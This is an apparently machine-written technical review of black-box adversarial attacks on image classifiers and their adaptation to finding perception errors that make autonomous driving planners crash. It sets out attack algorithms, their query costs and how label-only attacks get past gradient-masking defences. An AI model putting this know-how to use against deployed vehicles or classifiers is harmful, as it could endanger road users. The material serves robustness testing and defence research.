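# Black-box search for inputs that make autonomous driving planners fail

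## Driving planners, their failures, and what a black-box searcher can see

A driving planner is the part of an autonomous driving system that chooses the car's path and speed. Researchers call that car the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other traffic. A black-box search for failures uses no knowledge of the planner's internal workings to find inputs that make it break a driving rule, for instance by hitting another car. The searcher changes an input, runs the planner, looks at what happened and tries again. Engineers use such searches to find faults before a car reaches the road, but someone who wants to cause a crash could use them too. Many of the techniques come from work on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, and need some adjustment to work on driving planners.

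### One moment of driving

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h), and a van 20 metres ahead is travelling at 9 metres per second. A modular system processes this scene in stages. Cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, supply raw data. A perception module converts the data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and headings, and a tracker links each object to its earlier appearances. A prediction module estimates where the van will be over the next few seconds. The planner combines those predictions with a map and a route to produce a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats from the vehicle's new position.

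The planner receives the van only as an entry in a list. If the list is wrong (for example, the van is missing or placed two metres too far to the left), the planner can work exactly as designed and still produce a path that does not fit the real scene. Such a difference between the true scene and the scene the planner receives is a perception error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces between modules as brittle, partly because engineers may tune perception on detection metrics that have little to do with planning.

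An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with one learned model that maps sensor data directly to a planned path. The term has broadened to include many current systems that keep internal maps of occupied space or internal tokens for objects. Guan and colleagues count these as end-to-end because training shapes all of that structure around the final plan. In practice, a tester can edit a modular system's object list by hand, whereas an end-to-end planner may compute something similar but has no standard place to edit it. Not all learned planners are end-to-end, and many take an object list and a map as input, as a rule-following planner does.

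### Three kinds of planner

The simplest planner worth testing follows a formula. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to simulate motorway jams, and engineers later put it to work as a planner by fixing the car to the centre of its lane and letting the formula set the speed:

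$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it would hold on an empty road, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* the rate at which the gap closes. The desired gap *s*\* grows with speed and closing rate. The remaining symbols are settings: maximum acceleration *a*, comfortable braking *b*, standstill gap *s*₀, time headway *T*, and an exponent δ that Treiber and colleagues set to 4.

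In the van example, with illustrative settings of *v*₀ = 15 m/s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2.25 m/s², *s*₀ = 2 m and *T* = 1.5 s, the desired gap is 2 + 18 + 12 = 32 metres. The real gap is 20 metres, so the formula gives 1 − 0.41 − 2.56, or braking at about 2 m/s². Deleting the van from the object list removes the last term, and the formula then gives an acceleration of 0.59 m/s² towards the van.

Treiber and colleagues describe IDM as collision-free because it brakes much harder in an emergency. This assumes a single lane and a correct gap. A crash by an IDM planner is therefore usually a sign that one of these assumptions failed, for example because the gap was wrong or a car cut in very late.

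An optimisation-based planner searches possible motions for the one with the lowest penalty. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues, 2020) describes one that takes as input the predicted paths of other road users and an estimate of their uncertainty. It penalises slow progress and harsh acceleration or steering. Staying on the road and clear of others are hard constraints, which the solver may not violate to get a smoother ride. Nonlinear solvers can fail to find a solution even where one exists, so the planner first solves a simplified linear version of the problem, then uses the answer as the starting point for the full nonlinear one. The constraints protect the space where the prediction places other cars, so a wrong prediction makes them protect the wrong space.

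Learned planners take their behaviour from recorded driving. A recent example is the diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates two, four or eight candidate paths of eight seconds each, discards those that leave the road or lead to an immediate collision, and uses a learned scorer to pick one of the rest. Failures can come from either the candidates or the selection. When Pei and colleagues improved the candidates but kept an older selector, the quality of the best available path rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but that of the path the car drove fell from 89.82 to 89.64.

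### Rollouts and driving rules

A rollout is one run of a scenario with the planner driving. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities, a scenario lasts 15 seconds. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the simulation. The simulator supplies the observed scene, an agent model may predict how other road users will move, the planner proposes a path, and a controller turns that path into motion a real car could perform. The resulting scene is the input to the next step.

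A planner's choices affect the simulation only in closed-loop tests, where its output moves the ego vehicle. In nuPlan's open-loop tests, the ego vehicle follows the human driver's path, and the software only compares the planner's proposal with that path. A planner can do well in one type of test and badly in the other. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a small learned planner that received no information about other cars. It scored 86 out of 100 in open loop but only 50 and 54 in the two closed-loop tests, because small errors accumulated until the car drifted. The IDM scored 38 in open loop and 76 and 77 in closed loop. A search for crashes needs closed-loop tests, because an open-loop test cannot produce a crash.

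The tester must also choose how other road users behave. In a non-reactive closed-loop test, they replay their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so a recorded car may rear-end an ego vehicle that brakes where the human driver did not. The original benchmark paper, *NuPlan* (2021), cites earlier work in which such replay accounted for the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. Reactive tests reduce the problem by having the other vehicles follow the IDM, although nuPlan still replays pedestrians and cyclists. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM with learned models of road users. A searcher who ignores the difference between reactive and non-reactive traffic will collect crashes caused more by the replay than by the planner.

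Researchers use simulation terms differently. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) call their simulation "open-loop", although the ego vehicle replans throughout and only the other cars follow fixed paths. A nuPlan user would call that non-reactive closed-loop. They chose this setup for speed and saw very little difference from full simulation, but their scenarios involved little interaction between the cars.

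They also supply a convenient definition of failure. A driving rule is a function *r* that takes a whole rollout τ and returns one number, and the planner has broken the rule when *r*(τ) < 0. For collisions, they suggest the closest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user. An ordinary distance never drops below zero, so it helps to subtract a safety margin. With a margin of half a metre:

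$$r(\tau) = d_{\min}(\tau) - 0.5$$

If the ego vehicle's closest distance to the van is 0.8 metres, *r* is 0.3 and the planner passes. If the closest distance is 0.2 metres, *r* is −0.3 and the planner fails, even though the vehicles never touched. The inputs for which *r* is zero form the failure boundary, and several search methods work by moving along it.

In 2023 Dauner and colleagues found that the plain IDM beat every learned planner they tested in closed loop on nuPlan. They then built PDM-Closed, which runs the IDM with 15 combinations of target speed and lane position and picks the best result. By October 2026 the learned planner of Pei and colleagues averaged 85.62 over six nuPlan tests, against 84.49 for PDM-Closed, but PDM-Closed still scored higher in all three reactive tests. The PDM-Closed numbers came from earlier papers, so the comparison is rough. Rule-following planners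 still score close to learned ones, which makes them reasonable targets for a search.

### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines an adversarial example for a classifier as an input x̃ = x₀ + Δ that stays within a distance ε of the original x₀ but makes the network give a wrong answer. For a picture, x₀ is the list of pixel values, and ε is small enough that a person would not notice the change.

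To apply the definition to planners, we have to decide what replaces the wrong label and what "small" means when the input is a list of vehicles or the path of a nearby car. For the first, we can use the driving rule and call an input failure-inducing if *r* falls below zero. The second has no agreed answer, and the choice affects how alarming a result should be.

A wrong label also does not always lead to a crash, so a planner's failures should be judged by its rollouts. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level failures, such as a misread sign, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle itself violates its safety requirements. It cites experiments in which successful attacks on a model did not always change the vehicle's behaviour, largely because the attacks ignored physical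 properties such as braking limits and sensor positions.

### What one query reveals

A query is one call to the system under test. For an image classifier, that means submitting one picture and getting one answer. For a planner, it often means running a whole rollout, which takes a lot of computation. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks on classifiers by the information they use, and attacks on planners can be sorted the same way. The table does this for the rollout in which the ego vehicle came within 0.8 metres of the van. The derivative and the surrogate's value are invented for illustration.

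| Access | What one query returns | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The value of *r*, and how it would change with each input number | *r* = 0.3, falling by 0.4 for each metre that the van's reported position moves forward |
| Scores | The value of *r* | *r* = 0.3 |
| Decisions only | Pass or fail | Pass |
| Surrogate | Full detail about a stand-in model, and nothing about the target until the searcher tries the input there | *r* = 0.1 on the stand-in, with its derivatives; the target's result is unknown |

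With gradients, the searcher knows which way to change the input. They are hard to get here because *r* depends on the whole rollout, so the derivative has to pass through the planner, the car's motion and the simulator at every time step. Sadeghi and colleagues use "black-box" for systems without available gradients, so the term covers both score-based and decision-based search.

A searcher who sees scores can tell whether a change helped. With decisions only, a pass by 0.8 metres looks the same as a pass by 20 metres, so a searcher who starts from a safe rollout has no indication of where failures are. Brendel and colleagues argued that this decision-only setting matters most in practice, because deployed classifiers rarely expose their confidence scores. A simulator, however, records every position, so whoever runs a planner in one can compute *r* with almost no extra work. Sadeghi and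 colleagues nevertheless use only the sign of *r* in their search for perception errors, which is modelled on the Boundary Attack, a method for fooling classifiers from their labels alone. Decision-based search on a planner can therefore be a choice of method as well as a result of limited access.

In the surrogate approach, the attacker does most of the work without using the target. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes a version in which the attacker trains a substitute model on a small amount of data, uses full access to the substitute to find adversarial examples, and then presents them to the real target. This works only if the examples transfer, meaning that inputs found against the substitute also make the target fail.

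### Where the input can change

The most direct option is to edit the perceived scene. The tester deletes the van from the object list for half a second, or shifts it sideways, and passes the altered list to the planner without rendering a camera image. But real sensor readings might never produce that list, so the tester still has to argue that the perception error could happen.

A searcher can instead leave perception alone and change the scene, by altering a nearby car's path or a parked car's position. These changes need limits, because a searcher can easily cause a crash by steering another car into the ego vehicle. Such a failure is evidence against the planner only if it was avoidable, meaning that some feasible path would have kept the ego vehicle safe.

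The third place to change the input is the raw sensor data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, survey attacks that alter camera pixels, place printed patterns on real objects, or spoof and jam the sensors. They warn that errors at this level spread and grow as they pass through the rest of the system, but experiments cited by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that some of these errors never affect the vehicle's behaviour. In a modular system, a change to the pixels has to get past the detector and the tracker before it reaches the planner, whereas an end-to-end planner takes the pixels directly as input and has no separate object list to edit.

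### Testers and attackers

A tester usually owns the simulator. She can reset a scenario to the same instant repeatedly, edit the object list directly and read *r* after each rollout. A simulated crash uses only computing time. The hard part is judging whether a failure reveals a fault that engineers can fix, and whether it could plausibly occur on a road. Sadeghi and colleagues describe their method as this kind of testing and compare it to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program odd inputs to see what breaks.

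An outside attacker has few of these advantages. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the environment in which the vehicle operates, which rules out writing a false entry directly into the object list. The attacker may not know which planner the car runs, may get only a handful of attempts, and sees at best whether the car swerved or braked. Each attempt happens on a real road, where the van is not exactly 20 metres ahead. Published attacks make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change, and a result that assumes thousands of rollouts on the target applies to a tester or an insider. An outsider would more likely run the search on a surrogate planner and rely on the failures transferring to the target.

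## Finding adversarial images with labels alone and with gradients

The label-only Boundary Attack dates from 2017. Gradient-based attacks came earlier, and their results are the usual benchmark for how small an adversarial change can be.

### Attacks that use the gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class from the pixel values, and its label is the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function *J* measures how badly the scores fit the correct label *y*, and software differentiates *J* with respect to the network's weights θ in order to reduce it. The same software can differentiate *J* with respect to the pixels of an image *x* instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

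$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient is +1 for a pixel where a higher value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower value would. The attack therefore moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and it needs only one gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. If the model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε*mn*. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an illustrative *m* of 0.01, the score moves by about 10.5. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03. A search without gradients has to use queries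 to make up that difference.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the method to work. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, changing pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, although people can still read digits altered that much.

The fast gradient sign method takes the size of the change as given. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that works. For a linear classifier with two classes, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, the label depends on the sign of *f*, and the shortest way to change it is straight across the decision boundary, where *f* = 0:

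$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it as flat near the current point, moves the point to that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it moves toward the nearest approximate boundary. On GoogLeNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the average change was 0.19% of the image's magnitude, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool was slower, at 800 milliseconds per image compared with 80. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single size of change, ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the dataset, when many images would have needed a smaller one.

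Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built stronger attacks for three measures of distance: the number of pixels changed (L0), ordinary Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, write the objective for an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, as

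$$\min_{x'}\; D(x', x) + c\,\max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here *D* is the distance and the *Z*s are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The second term stays positive while the correct class leads and stops falling once a wrong class leads by κ. The constant *c* sets the trade-off between keeping the distance small and reaching that lead. An optimiser follows the gradient of the whole expression for many steps, which is slow but usually gives a small change. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed the label of an ImageNet photograph by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

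### The Boundary Attack, step by step

Because labels give no guidance around a correctly classified image, the Boundary Attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original:

1. Draw every pixel at random until the classifier gives a label other than the original's. For a targeted attack, which needs one particular wrong label, take any image that the classifier already assigns to that class.
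2. Make a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image constant. Its length is a fraction δ of that distance.
3. If the label is still wrong, make a second step straight towards the original, reducing the distance by a fraction ε.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous image and draw another sideways step.

The attack also adjusts both step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack shortens δ. If the share is half or more, it lengthens δ. It adjusts ε in a similar way, based on the success rate of the inward steps, and it has converged when ε approaches zero.

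A few moves can be illustrated in two dimensions, with the original image at (0, 0) and a classifier that is wrong wherever the first coordinate is 3 or more. The closest misclassified point is (3, 0), at a distance of 3. The search starts at (4, 3), at a distance of 5, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A sideways step can only go clockwise or anticlockwise around the original.

| Sideways step | Position after it | Position after inward step | Label | Distance afterwards |
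|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticlockwise | (3.32, 3.74) | (2.99, 3.36) | Correct, so rejected | 5.00 |
| Clockwise | (4.52, 2.14) | (4.07, 1.93) | Wrong, so kept | 4.50 |
| Clockwise | (4.37, 1.08) | (3.93, 0.97) | Wrong, so kept | 4.05 |
| Clockwise | (4.05, 0.17) | (3.64, 0.15) | Wrong, so kept | 3.65 |
| Clockwise | (3.60, −0.57) | (3.24, −0.52) | Wrong, so kept | 3.28 |
| Anticlockwise | (3.28, 0.14) | (2.95, 0.13) | Correct, so rejected | 3.28 |

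From a distance of 3.28, any inward step of 10% ends at 2.95, which is closer than the nearest wrong-label point, so every further try would fail until the attack reduced ε. All six sideways steps kept the wrong label, so a longer run would also have increased δ.

The procedure does not depend on images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* points out that it accepts any yes-or-no criterion, differentiable or not, as long as the searcher can find one input that meets it. Whether a planner breaks a driving rule is such a criterion. However, the result can depend on the starting point. Ten runs on the same photograph reached essentially two different solutions, at similar distances from the original.

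### Similar distortion at very different cost

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with the three gradient attacks on 1,000 images from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 250 from ImageNet. The score was the median, across images, of the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of pixel values, so lower is better. They also counted how often each attack ran the network, averaged over 20 images. A forward pass produces a prediction, and a backward pass produces a gradient. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, the results were:

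| Attack | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 10 | not given | not given |
| DeepFool | 0.75 | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 | 1,200,000 | 0 |

Using labels alone, the Boundary Attack found smaller image changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack and only slightly larger ones than DeepFool. The scores use squared pixel changes, which exaggerates the gaps, so a score ten times lower means a typical pixel change about three times smaller. The ranking varied by dataset, with Carlini and Wagner's attack scoring best of the four on MNIST and the Boundary Attack scoring best on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner designed their gradient attack to produce a particular wrong label, and it did better at that task than the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested.

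Getting within a third of DeepFool's distortion took 1.2 million predictions, compared with a few dozen passes for DeepFool. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one such attack would take about 11 hours. Most of the predictions go into final refinement, so a searcher who only needs a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, an image that started as a dalmatian clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a dalmatian.

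Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brand logos and one that recognizes celebrities, using only the name each model returned. The attacks succeeded, but most of the changes scored between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², thousands of times higher than on ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

### Estimating the boundary's direction from labels

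In the worked example, the first anticlockwise try failed and the attack threw the answer away. The failure was informative, because it meant that the boundary lay in that direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well as the successes. Let φ be +1 when the label is wrong and −1 when it is correct. At a point *x* on the boundary, their method tries *B* random directions *u*, each a unit vector, at a small distance δ, and averages them:

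$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x, \delta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

The estimate averages the directions after reversing those that lead to a correct label, so it points roughly straight across the boundary into the wrong-label region. Chen and colleagues prove that, on a smooth boundary, the expected estimate aligns with the gradient of *S* as δ shrinks to zero, where *S* is the score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class. The searcher never sees *S*.

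Each round of HopSkipJump starts with a binary search between the current wrong-label image and the original, repeatedly halving the gap to find a point on the boundary. The formula then estimates a direction at that point. Finally, the method takes a long step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.

For the straight boundary used above, a binary search from (4, 3) towards the origin stops at about (3, 2.25), which is 3.75 from the origin. Suppose the four random directions are (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, −0.96), and only the first and third lead to a wrong label. Reversing the other two and averaging all four gives (0.66, 0.12), about 10 degrees away from the true direction (1, 0). The first step is as long as the current distance, 3.75, and ends near (6.69, 2.92). Searching back towards the origin from there gives (3, 1.31), at a distance of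 3.27. This one round reduces the distance by about as much as all the Boundary Attack moves in the table combined.

Four directions would be far too few for an image with 150,528 values, so HopSkipJump begins with 100 per round and uses more in later rounds to make the estimate less noisy. It also subtracts the average value of φ, because a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary and one of the two labels then tends to dominate the sample.

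The binary searches depend on a sharp boundary, and the whole attack requires many queries very close to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender could therefore limit such queries or add an "unknown" class for inputs on which the classifier is unsure.

### Searching over directions

Cheng and colleagues had taken a different route a year earlier with an attack called OPT. Labels change abruptly, so a loss built from them is a step function: flat almost everywhere, with nothing for an optimiser to follow. The distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly as the searcher turns, however, and labels are enough to measure it. For a direction θ from the original image *x*₀, OPT defines

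$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 \;:\; \text{the label at } x_0 + \lambda\,\tfrac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \text{ is wrong}\Big\}$$

and looks for the direction with the smallest *g*. In the two-dimensional example, *g* is 3.75 in the direction of (4, 3), and it falls steadily to 3 as the direction turns towards (1, 0). OPT measures *g* by moving along the direction until the label changes and then refining the result with a binary search. To find out which way to turn, it measures *g* again in slightly different directions, 20 per step in the experiments. Each of these measurements costs several queries.

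On ImageNet, OPT reached an average distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. Cheng and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient, and found imperceptible changes within 30,000 queries.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) often avoids a full measurement of *g* by checking only whether a small turn makes the distance longer or shorter, which takes one query. If the boundary is 3.75 away in the current direction, the searcher tries the new direction at 3.75. A wrong label there means the boundary is closer in the new direction. This method cut the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10 across the models and datasets tested.

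RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, simplifies the set of directions instead. It limits the largest change to any pixel and considers only directions in which every pixel goes fully up or fully down, so the search only has to choose a sign for each pixel. RayS starts with all the signs the same, flips a large block of them, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. It needs no gradient estimate, but it still uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in promising directions.

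*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) removes most of those remaining queries. Its approximation decision boundary method makes two block flips at a time and compares the two new directions by testing both at the same distance from the original image. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction has the closer boundary, and the method does not need to find the exact distance. If both labels are wrong, it repeats the test at a shorter distance, and if both are correct, at a longer one. When neither direction gives a wrong label at the best distance found so far, it drops both after two queries.

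The speed of this method depends on the distance tested. Suppose each direction has probability *a* of a boundary inside that distance, independently of the other. The test then separates the two directions with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *a* is one half. A variant called ADBA-md therefore tests at the estimated median boundary distance, and should need two tests, or four queries, on average. The independence assumption is a simplification, but the measured averages were between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison. RayS used about 10 for one binary search.

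### What a fixed number of queries achieves

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT on 100 ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer network. The table gives the median Euclidean distance for untargeted attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
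| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

A distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 levels out of 255 in each colour value, and 0.84 to about half a level. HopSkipJump was best at all three query budgets, but the Boundary Attack and OPT swapped ranks between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so calling one attack "more efficient" means little without stating the budget. Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, were much harder, and HopSkipJump's distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

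More recent work usually fixes both the budget and the permitted change, and counts successes. Wang and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and a change of at most 0.05 to any pixel value, and attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of six classifiers. On ResNet-50 they report:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
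| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 332 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 273 |

With only 1,000 queries, both versions of the new method succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%, while the other three stayed below 30%. Under this kind of limit, the advance since 2017 is large, since attacks now need hundreds of queries where the Boundary Attack needs many thousands. The gain over RayS is smaller. ADBA-md roughly halves the number of queries but barely changes the success rate, which was already near 100%.

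Later papers use RayS as a benchmark or build on it. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses it as a standard benchmark, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) keeps its objective but changes the search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds acceleration techniques to the search over directions.

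Information about the local boundary is hard to use early in a targeted attack, when the image is still far from the original. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports better results than HopSkipJump and several later methods for budgets below 1,000 queries. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker starts from one or more example images of the target class and must reach a preset label within limits on both distance and queries.

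### Why label-only attacks survive gradient masking

Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the classifier harder to fool. The best-known is defensive distillation, in which the defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a constant *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. After training, the second network skips the division, so its scores are effectively *T* times larger than in training.

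With two classes and a lead of 5 for the correct one, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. If *T* is 20, the lead grows to 100 and the probability drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of the usual training loss shrinks with it until a computer rounds it to zero, so attacks that follow this gradient have no direction in which to change the image. In early tests, such attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 95%.

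Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that defensive distillation gave little protection because it left the adversarial examples in place. They changed a standard attack by artificially reducing the network's scores before converting them into probabilities, and made two other minor changes. The modified attack fooled a distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images.

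A label-only attack does not need the repair. Multiplying all the scores by 20 does not change which is highest, so the labels and the boundary stay the same. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, where the fast gradient sign method failed completely. The median squared distance rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the distance itself about one and a half times as large. Retraining a network also changes its boundary somewhat, but the adversarial examples remained after distillation.

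Randomness can also spoil gradients. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a classifier that samples many points around each image and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 queries and a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel, the attack succeeded on 82% of MNIST images. It converged more slowly and was unstable at first, because labels near the boundary varied between queries and caused errors in the binary search. Chen and colleagues fixed this by making the search coarser.

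Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on adversarial examples, held up much better. Under the same 0.3 limit, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images even with 50,000 queries, and a gradient attack with full access to the network succeeded on 7.4%. This defence moves the boundary away from the images instead of hiding the direction to it, so a label-only attack has no advantage. Testers can use label-only attacks to tell the two cases apart, because a network that resists gradient attacks but not label-only ones was never robust.

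### Faults in published comparisons

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that many comparisons were unfair to the older method. Some papers gave their own attack more information than the attacks they compared it with. When Suya and colleagues gave one such baseline the same access to surrogate models, the result overturned the original paper's claim. They also criticise comparing surrogate-based attacks by their number of optimisation steps, because attackers care about elapsed time and some attacks with quick steps do better when all attacks run for the same amount of time.

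According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation tends to do better when the goal is to make the smallest possible change to the image, and random search tends to do better when the change only has to stay under a fixed limit, especially a limit on the largest change to any pixel. Wang and colleagues' test used a fixed limit on the change, so it favours RayS and its successors over HopSkipJump.

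That may not account for the whole gap. Chen and colleagues report that, after 5,000 queries on a 50-layer ImageNet network, the largest change to any pixel had a median of 0.017 across attacks. More than half of those attacks would therefore have stayed within a limit of 0.05. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 12.7% with twice as many queries, and do not explain the difference. Until someone reconciles the two findings, the low success rate is best treated as a result for one set-up.

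The mean query counts in the same comparison evidently cover only successful attacks, which makes a method look more efficient than it is if it succeeds on easy images and fails on the rest. HopSkipJump averaged 1,220 queries on ResNet-50, slightly fewer than RayS, although it failed on 87% of the images. If each failure had counted as the full 10,000 queries, its average would have been above 8,700.

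Even a careful query count treats all queries as equally undesirable, but an attacker might have more reason to avoid some, such as those that trigger an alarm. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that all existing decision-based attacks treat queries as equal, and modifies HopSkipJump to make fewer of the queries the attacker most wants to avoid. The original HopSkipJump samples directions evenly, so close to half of its queries fall on each side of the boundary, regardless of which side is worse for the attacker.

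## Searching for perception errors that make a planner fail

In 2023 Sadeghi and three colleagues at the British company Five AI adapted the Boundary Attack to driving planners. They asked whether a perception system could score very highly on the usual tests of object detection and still cause a crash. They corrupt the list of vehicles that a planner receives and search for the least corruption that makes the planner break a driving rule. They call such an input an adversarial perception error.

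### The goal

Sadeghi and colleagues measure how close a corrupted list of vehicles is to the true one with a perception metric, a score that engineers already use to rate detectors. Let *y* be the true sequence of scenes in a rollout and *ŷ* the sequence that the planner receives. The metric *m*(*ŷ*, *y*) equals 1 when the two are identical and falls as the errors get worse. If *T*(α) contains every rollout whose perception quality is above α, the task is to

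$$\text{maximise } \alpha \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_{\tau \in T(\alpha)} r(\tau) < 0$$

The answer is the highest perception quality at which some rollout still breaks the rule.

The search can't try every possible *ŷ*, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest quality at which the planner crashes. One crash at a quality of 0.95 proves that the true maximum is at least 0.95, but there may be crashes at 0.99 too. A low result can therefore mean either that the planner copes well with errors or that the search missed crashes at higher quality.

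At each time step, the search can shift or rotate a vehicle, or remove it from the list. Sizes and speeds stay correct. The search never adds a vehicle, so it cannot find a crash in which the planner swerves to avoid a car that does not exist.

### Hiding one vehicle at a time

Like the Boundary Attack, the search has to start from a failure. A planner that cannot see a vehicle at all is quite likely to hit it, so the first phase begins by hiding vehicles. It has four steps:

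1. Run the scenario with perfect perception.
2. For each vehicle, run it again with that vehicle missing from the list throughout. Keep the vehicles whose absence leads to a collision.
3. For each of these, find the latest moment at which the vehicle can disappear, assuming that it never comes back, and still cause a collision.
4. Keep that starting moment and find the earliest moment at which the vehicle can reappear without preventing the collision.

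Steps 3 and 4 use bisection, another name for binary search. (The printed formula for the hidden interval has its two cases the wrong way round, with the vehicle visible inside the interval and missing outside it. The written description matches the steps above.)

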